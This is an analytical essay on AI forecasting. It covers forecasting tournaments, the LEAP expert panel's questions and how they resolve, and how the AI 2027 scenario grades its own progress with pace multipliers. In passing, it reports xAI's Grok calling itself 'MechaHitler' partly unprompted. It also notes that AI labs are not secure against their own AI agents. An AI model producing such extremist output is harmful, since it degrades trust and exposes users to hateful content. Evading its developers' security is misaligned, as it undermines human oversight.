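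The lack of an observed correlation is also fairly weak evidence that skill and views on risk are unrelated. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, particularly when several questions had correlated outcomes. If only a tenth of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would appear as roughly 0.13, which a sample of 169 people can't reliably distinguish from zero.

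Murphy and colleagues tried a similar comparison with members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts were again weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. Less accurate people tended to expect faster progress on AI-discovered drugs and self-driving taxis, while more accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI.

Even if early milestones can't show which forecasters to trust, each forecaster can still use them to check whether the world is the one they expected. For example, a hypothetical superforecaster in 2022 might have given a 10% chance that AI was on a very fast course. They might have given an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 15% chance on that course and a 1% chance otherwise, or about 2.4% overall, which is close to what superforecasters actually said. After the gold, Bayes' rule raises their probability of the fast course from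 10% to about 63%. This calculation doesn't depend on their rank among other forecasters, so the tournament's result doesn't affect it.

But the calculation depends on the 15% and the 1%, and a forecaster who supplies them after the result is known can choose numbers that justify any conclusion. Christiano said in advance how far a gold would move his views, and tournament organizers could ask all participants to do the same.

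### The question about Nick Bostrom

Question 51 in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Bostrom wrote a well-known book on superintelligence and co-wrote the survey that Grace and colleagues later built on. Because he is the named judge, resolving the question doesn't depend on a chatbot contest still being held or a benchmark staying current.

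The trouble is that forecasters have to predict Bostrom as well as AI. If *A* is the arrival of AGI in the forecaster's own sense of the term, the chance that he affirms it is

P(*A*) × P(he affirms, given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(he affirms, given not *A*).

Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, and a 50% chance that Bostrom would acknowledge it, should answer about 5%, the same as someone who gives AGI a 5% chance and is certain he would acknowledge it.

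A post by the researcher Rose Hadshar, written with the institute, gives the forecasts for this question and for a follow-up survey. The follow-up included a written definition of AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that had transformed the world about as profoundly.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
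| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070, written definition | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would announce AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI under the written definition by 2070. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts for Bostrom's announcement gives about 42% by 2070, about three times the figure for the written definition. The experts' answers show the same gap. The most likely explanation is that participants expected Bostrom to call something AGI well before it could replace all human labour. Some of the difference may also arise because more people answered the follow-up survey and they had no reward for accuracy. ChatGPT came out while that survey was running, but this should have raised the later forecasts, so it doesn't explain why they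 were lower.

Only five domain experts answered the question about Bostrom. They gave 9% for 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, but one expert with a different opinion could have changed the experts' figure a great deal. Bostrom, who judges the question, was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the last of the three forecasts probably depends on whoever replaces him as judge.

The tournament's second AGI question combined the Montezuma's Revenge test from the weaker Metaculus question with tests much like three from the stronger one, but left out the model car test. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Since hardly anybody is trying to meet the Montezuma's Revenge condition, the question may well still be open when Bostrom gives his first answer.

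### A panel that answers every month

The institute's second study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. It sends a new set of questions roughly every month to a panel that started with 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues plan to continue the study for at least three years. They try to get considered answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

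Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between forecasters and the rest from each forecaster's own uncertainty, so it would be very useful to know which forecasters to believe. LEAP has some questions that resolve as early as the end of 2025 and others that run to 2040 or later. It should eventually have many more resolved AI questions than the tournament did.

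Asking the same people again also solves a problem with the Metaculus forecasts and the surveys of researchers, where the median can change just because different people answered. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first wave, on how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On this scale credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the invention of agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Those are real changes of mind, but the answers won't be scored, since the institute told panelists from the start that it would not resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective".

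Most LEAP questions do have criteria, and some are unusually careful. The FrontierMath question is about the best score by certain dates on the first three tiers of problems. Its criteria cover changes to the problems, which Epoch AI later made. In that case, the institute will pay for a test on the original set, as it stood in April 2025, or, if that isn't possible, consult at least three outside experts.

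The rule that protects the question from a change of test could backfire. The later audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. If those errors made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician might score as little as 58% on that set. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and a model has already scored 87% on the corrected problems. The rule might therefore produce a verdict that AI fell short, unless the institute decides that a faulty test isn't credible.

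Forecasters can also interpret a carefully drafted question in different ways. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because, even after extensive checks, forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

More recent waves have moved closer to the risks that the 2022 tournament was about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the chance of smaller harms from AI, and the date when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The next wave, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits such as longer lives. Someone's record of forecasting small AI disasters seems a better guide to their judgement about large ones than their record on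 reading tests or hydrogen prices.

### AGI by majority vote

In the spring 2026 wave, LEAP panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system on public sale that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
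- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as arriving when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than nine in ten lawyers but worse than the best could meet only the main text's definition, while one that beat the best lawyer at fifty times the cost could meet only the footnote's. The forecasts probably refer to the main text's definition, because it is much more specific and describes the question panelists were asked.

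The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2058 on a straight line between the published points. Medians from many people don't combine exactly, but quoting the forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes it sound about eight years more optimistic than it is.

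Unlike a single judge such as Bostrom, a panel can continue after a member dies by replacing them. It can also overlook a trivial failure. Read literally, "every" means that one unusual desk job AI can't do could delay a declaration of AGI for years, but panelists would presumably vote yes anyway.

The panel's membership might decide a close vote, though. Murphy and colleagues described the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy researchers for a question in the first wave, but as 30% computer scientists and 20% economists for a question in the second. Suppose that 60% of computer scientists, 30% of economists and half of everybody else think AGI has arrived. Then 52% of the first panel would vote yes, but only 49% of the second would. The institute has said for other questions that it would recruit or reweight a panel to keep the mixture similar,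 which would help here. But it has planned for at least three years of LEAP, and a vote in 2050 would need an organization that lasts much longer.

Voting also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. In the first wave, the institute described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues summarize this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario, but a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", in which case it would clearly lose, or because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it.

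The panelists may also find that no scenario fits. In the slow one, AI "rarely" produces novel solutions to difficult problems, while household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. By late 2026, AI was already producing such solutions more often than that in mathematics, but there had been no comparable advance in housework. The panelists will have to decide how to weigh the proof of a famous theorem against robots that can do plumbing, and the institute gave them no rule for doing so.

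### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

The same spring wave included a much nearer milestone, the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts'.

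The experts' forecast was reasonable, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues had reported. Its weak point was the starting value, because a published record describes the best model that METR has finished testing, and a better one may already exist. If the trend had started from 3.1 hours in May instead, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by the end of the year and eight hours around February 2027, whereas the median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

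Another LEAP question had a misleading baseline. Panelists forecasting the share of American working hours that would involve generative AI saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the same research implied 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% by 2030 was therefore nine times the baseline they saw, but little more than four times the revised figure.

Coding forecasts proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

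However, the change was smaller than the number makes it seem. One reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The question also counts the best result, and the problems change over time, so there are many chances for a lucky score. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. Ten such models with independent results would have an 83% chance of producing at least one score that high.

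Superforecasters raised the same objection to a LEAP question about their own profession. The question concerned ForecastBench, which the institute runs to compare AI systems with a group of superforecasters from 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to overtake them by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Others noted that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about chance is correct. A question can avoid this problem by requiring the same system to pass twice, on fresh problems.

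### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

The mathematics question has the most striking mismatch between a milestone and its criteria. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

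Some of the optimists relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Pessimists replied that people have spent whole careers on these problems without success. One specialist wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do creative work of this kind "at all".

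Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, within about fourteen months. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that appeared correct to mathematicians, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

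So AI has reached the milestone, but the LEAP question hasn't resolved. Its criteria, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, require two further steps:

- the Clay Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI;
- if people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it.

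Without a report from the Clay Institute, the question resolves no.

The second step looks easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpoge chose the approach and watched Claude supply key steps that he didn't yet fully understand. Brian Conrey, a leading authority on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof. A separate paper claiming to prove the hypothesis without AI appeared on the same day. If it held up, a panelist might doubt that AI was needed, but that seems unlikely to sway a majority.

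The first step is the obstacle. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance" in a statement reproduced in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, but he went on to describe a long and difficult journey to real understanding. Hours after the announcement, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. Early in December he said of the prize, "We haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. A strict judge would say that the institute has praised an announcement but not yet reported a solution.

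The criteria don't require the institute to award the prize, although many forecasters assumed they did. To win the prize, a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and survive two years of scrutiny, and several pessimists argued that this made a yes by 2027, or even 2030, nearly impossible. If the institute added the Riemann hypothesis to its list of solved problems next year, the question could resolve yes for all three dates.

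If the Clay Mathematics Institute waits until it awards a prize, the pessimists will have been right about the dates. Alpoge has released computer code and a four-page note but no journal article, so the two-year wait hasn't begun, and the 2027 question would resolve no. More than seven years passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier. A similar delay would push the award for the Riemann hypothesis past 2030, so a proof from 2026 would resolve no for the first two dates and yes for the third.

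An expert who gave the median forecast of 10% for 2027 will have a Brier score of 0.81 if the Clay Institute reports a solution in time and 0.01 if it doesn't. The best scores might go to people who doubted that AI could do the mathematics at all, or to people who had read the prize rules. LEAP's researchers hope to use accuracy scores to decide whose forecasts for 2040 to believe, but a score based partly on this question would reward knowledge of the institute's procedures.

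The institute could have asked about the proof and its recognition separately. One question would resolve when independent checkers accept a formal proof and specialists confirm that it states the right theorem, and the other when the Clay Institute recognizes the proof. The first question would have resolved yes by now, and the experts who had said 10% would already know they had underestimated AI.

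## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its pace

A question like LEAP's on the Millennium problems resolves yes or no, with no credit for coming close. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years of AI with dates and numbers throughout. The group now grades its own forecasts by estimating how fast AI is progressing relative to the story. It estimated about 65% of the predicted pace for 2025, and about 75% by August 2026. This method gets useful information out of predictions that yes-or-no scoring would mark wrong, but it leaves a lot to the grader's judgement, and it isn't obvious what would count as failure.

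### From a story to dated numbers

The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a scenario before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 blog post about the years to 2026 got the broad course of events right, though some dates were well off. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. OpenAI hired him the year after the post, and he left in 2024.

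Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027* "as concrete and quantitative as possible" because they found claims about the future often "frustratingly vague". Their story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and its series of models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The story gives benchmark scores, revenues, company valuations, amounts of computing power and estimates of how much AI speeds up research, most of them tied to a particular month.

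The year in the title was the most likely one for the big events, and when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the median can fall after the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 at publication, and Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 from three sets of forecasters for its first big milestone.

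A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title odd because, by the forecasters' own beliefs, the warning "will be falsified immediately before it is needed". The reply was that 2027 was the most likely year in all the forecasts. That is a fair defence of the forecast but a weaker one of the title, which most readers will take as a prediction.

### The milestones

The first big milestone, the superhuman coder, has unusually exact conditions. Using 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include building and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 180,000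 copies of its best engineer.

An outsider could check very little of this, because companies don't publish their computing budgets in enough detail, or how long their engineers take on each task. With a company's permission, an auditor could time the agents on a sample of past tasks and work out the cost.

The cost condition also affects the predicted date. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, forecasters from FutureSearch objected that the AI Futures Project assumed the price of running a model would keep falling about 50-fold a year. They expected closer to tenfold, which contributed to a predicted delay of about ten months. They also thought large teams of agents would struggle to divide up work and combine the results.

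The later milestones have fewer numbers. The table lists them in rough order of difficulty, with definitions from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* and the group's more recent updates.

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| Superhuman coder | Meet the cost, number and speed conditions above |
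| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the best human AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Be vastly better than the best human AI researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Be vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task |

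To count as "vastly better," the superintelligent researcher must be ahead of the superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and an automated version of a typical researcher at a leading company. Nobody can apply this definition yet, because doing so would require a scale of research ability on which such gaps can be measured.

The automated coder replaced the superhuman coder as the main coding milestone in the group's later forecasts. It is somewhat easier to reach and much easier to explain, but it depends on a choice that no company will face. A survey could approximate that choice. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That question was hypothetical and covered researchers as well as software engineers. Still, a company could ask its managers the milestone's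 exact question every quarter and publish the results, which would make the milestone checkable.

### A pace instead of a verdict

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) introduced the pace multiplier in February. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is on schedule, 2 means that it is moving twice as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In simplified form,

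pace = *s*/*t*,

where *t* is the number of months since publication and *s* is the number of months the story takes to reach the value actually observed.

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly 2.5/6, or 0.4 times the scenario's. A judge who checked only whether any company was worth $500 billion by June would have recorded a miss, but not how late the milestone came.

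The table shows how the main predictions for 2025 turned out.

| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
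| AI's speed-up of AI research | Clear growth from an early-2025 baseline | By the end of 2025, about where the story had started |

SWE-bench was the clearest miss. The score rose 2.5 points, while AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13. Assuming linear progress, that is about 0.19 times the predicted pace. Respondents to a separate survey of one-year forecasts also overestimated the score.

Overall, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 58% to 66%, depending on how it averaged, and used 65% as its headline. It then extended the calculation to the events that readers care about most. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take

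21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which gives a period from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this it arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. The scenario mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026, but its progress in 2027 depends on AI doing the research. Revenue grew on schedule, but that is only weak evidence that AI will drive progress in this way at all.

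### How judgement enters the average

The group calculated the 65% by averaging the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing, and then averaging the categories. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Both figures are higher than 65% largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

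The next table applies the same arithmetic to each total, without the adjustment for slower growth.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

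The choice of average therefore moves the projected date of superintelligence by about a year and a half on the same evidence. The group sensibly uses categories to keep computing from counting for nearly half of the grade, since it thinks most of the uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing can achieve. This choice also gives the group a less favorable total.

The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which curve is used, because the AI 2027 group published a wrong one in April 2025. Its graph was meant to show how the horizon would grow if events followed the scenario. By the end of the year, the 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that the group's model actually implied. A judge of a forecasting question would have to use 0.66, because it compares progress with the forecast readers saw. The 1.04 figure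 is easier to justify as a measure of whether the group's view of AI was right.

The group has since revised the 80% horizon that the scenario implies for the end of 2026. The April 2025 model gives about three working weeks, while a path at the same speed in the newer model gives about a year. METR's published record in May was 3 hours 6 minutes. Even if that doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, far short of either figure.

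METR also changed its measurements in early 2026, moving to a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which recent progress looked faster than on the old set. The AI Futures Project had to adjust its grade for the new tasks. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the revision and partly because new models had kept up the fast trend. That raises the implied growth over a year from about 4.5 times to 8 times. The new doubling time alone doesn't show how much of the change came from better AI and how much from different tasks.

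The group revised its estimate of how much AI speeds up research more than any other estimate, because nobody observes that quantity directly. AI 2027 assumed that AI tools were already helping when it was published. METR then ran a randomized trial and found that experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 tools. The group lowered its estimate for early 2025 in response, but graded the later figure against the original story.

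Suppose the scenario predicted that AI would multiply the speed of research by 1.1 in April 2025 and by 1.3 at the end of the year, and the group later decided that the true figures were 0.9 and 1.1. The increase would match the prediction, but the pace would be zero because the year-end figure would equal the scenario's starting value. That grade would correctly show that the speed-up was smaller than predicted, but would wrongly suggest that it had not grown.

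### The August regrade

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Its extrapolation, which uses 75%, puts full coding automation in about August 2027.

Part of the rise might come from a change in what the update counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power because there was too little data, and began to grade AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. Dropping old predictions makes sense when the aim is to measure the current pace, but dropping a score near 0.2 also raises the average. The update doesn't give a figure for the old list of predictions, so readers can't tell how much of the ten-point rise reflects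 faster progress.

The forecasters' biggest miss was public awareness of AI, which they had chosen to measure with a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thought the underlying prediction was wrong too, and that people who work on AI overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

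Another objection was that public awareness shouldn't affect the extrapolation, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people have heard of it. That seems right to me, but removing the category would have raised the estimated pace, so the decision would have been more convincing in April 2025, before anyone knew it would have that effect.

### Right in spirit

Many of the scenario's statements have no numbers, and the group graded those by rereading them and commenting. In February it concluded that most of them were on pace.

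Some of these grades are generous. AI 2027 predicted that companies would instruct coding agents through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. The agents became more independent, but few people instructed them through chat, and the group judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct. The scenario also predicted that nothing as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024 would happen again unless users prompted it. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly on its own, and the group left the grade unclear. A passage about how companies train their models was right, but the group admitted that it was already true at publication.

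The group also recorded misses. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap among the top American companies was zero to two months. In the story, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. OpenBrain could also protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then. The group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of this because they weren't secure against their own AI agents, though it added that their protection of the models themselves might deserve a better grade.

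AI 2027 predicted that China's best model would be "about six months behind." One copy of the August update puts the gap at about four months and another at seven, and both rate the prediction as basically right. Both numbers are reasonably close to six, but AI 2027 doesn't specify how large an error would make the prediction wrong.

### Outside gradings

In 2026, a third-party tracker of 53 predictions from the story listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its creator adds the first three groups and gets 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that can't be tested yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the emerging ones too raises it to 87%. The tracker isn't fully independent, because its creator uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one reference point.

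Its most interesting finding is that dangers have tended to arrive before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. In the scenario, Agent-2 becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a preview of its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The pace for that one prediction was roughly 1.8, about nine times the pace for SWE-bench.

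Naam judged the scenario much less favourably after comparing it with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He found that it greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. This comparison is a slightly unfair way to grade the forecast, which concerned METR's well-specified tasks and not everyday requests. It is stronger as an objection to using the time horizon as a proxy for how much work AI can take over.

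### Can the scenario fail?

A critic could say that a pace multiplier lets a scenario's predictions be postponed indefinitely without ever being graded wrong. Suppose that AI stopped improving after reaching the level the story gives for month 10. After 20 months the pace would be 0.5, and the event the story places at month 21 would move to month 42. After 40 months the pace would be 0.25, and the same event would move to month 84. The predicted date would always be about twice as far from publication as the present day.

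Before estimating a pace, a grader using the AI Futures Project's method has to check whether events are "roughly on track, or are veering off in a different direction entirely". If AI had stalled, or if companies had abandoned coding agents for something else, the scenario would fail this check and the grader should not calculate a multiplier.

That is a good rule, but the group hasn't published a threshold for it. The scenario could count as having failed if the average pace fell below 0.5. Another test could use the spread between individual paces, since a world that is merely slower than the scenario should be slower at everything. If the limit were a factor of three, the scenario might already have failed, given a pace of 0.19 on SWE-bench and around 1.8 on hacking. I wouldn't put much weight on the SWE-bench figure, which covers only about three months. Still, the spread suggests that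 reality differs from the scenario in how fast different areas progress relative to each other, as well as in overall pace.

The group also publishes probabilities, which can turn out to be wrong. In August Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. If there were still none in May 2030, something he gave only a 10% chance would have happened. Eli Lifland, who leads much of the group's forecasting, gave a 90% chance of arrival by October 2070, so the same outcome would count far less against his forecast. Since August, all these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments forced a long pause, whoever scores the forecasts would presumably have to void them.

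### The forecasts lengthen, then shorten

The group moved its forecasts both earlier and later while it was grading its past predictions. The table gives the median dates forecast by the two people with the longest forecasting record. The first and last rows are only roughly comparable with the others because the milestones differ.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
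| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, mostly because of a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In early 2026, new AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept METR's time horizon on its fast trend, and the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the milestone required. Impressed by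 Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, if any does. It preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If *U* is today's multiplier, *d* the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, and *A* the multiplier at which the automated coder arrives, the wait is

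*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated *U* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *A* = 20, which gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The answer is very sensitive to *U*, which is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The formula gives May 2029 if *U* is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. The trend in Anthropic's surveys is also unreliable, because the earlier figure of 1.25 was a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the later one was a different kind of average.

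One reader raised the more basic objection that a multiplier measures how much faster programmers work with AI, so even a large one doesn't apply to a company without programmers. Because an automated coder has to work alone, the reader argued, evidence that AI can work without people should count for more than evidence that it helps them.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice the historical rate. It said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and the same calculation turns METR's range into roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times.

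The November figure greatly surprised the forecasters. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The figure is also about five months ahead of the original scenario, since the world reached the scenario's 24th month after only 19 months, a pace of 24/19, or nearly 1.3. In August, AI's effect on research had been among the predictions furthest behind schedule. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the November one covers overall progress at a single company, but the reversal shows how little anyone had known about the quantity that matters most to the scenario.

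Lifland and colleagues then forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research work is automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that had a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The median date in those was February 2027.

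I trust that last method least because it relies on the few simulations that happened to match the surprising result, and they came from a model that had just made a large error the group hadn't explained. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a lower speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. All the forecasters nevertheless concluded that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will exist before 2028.

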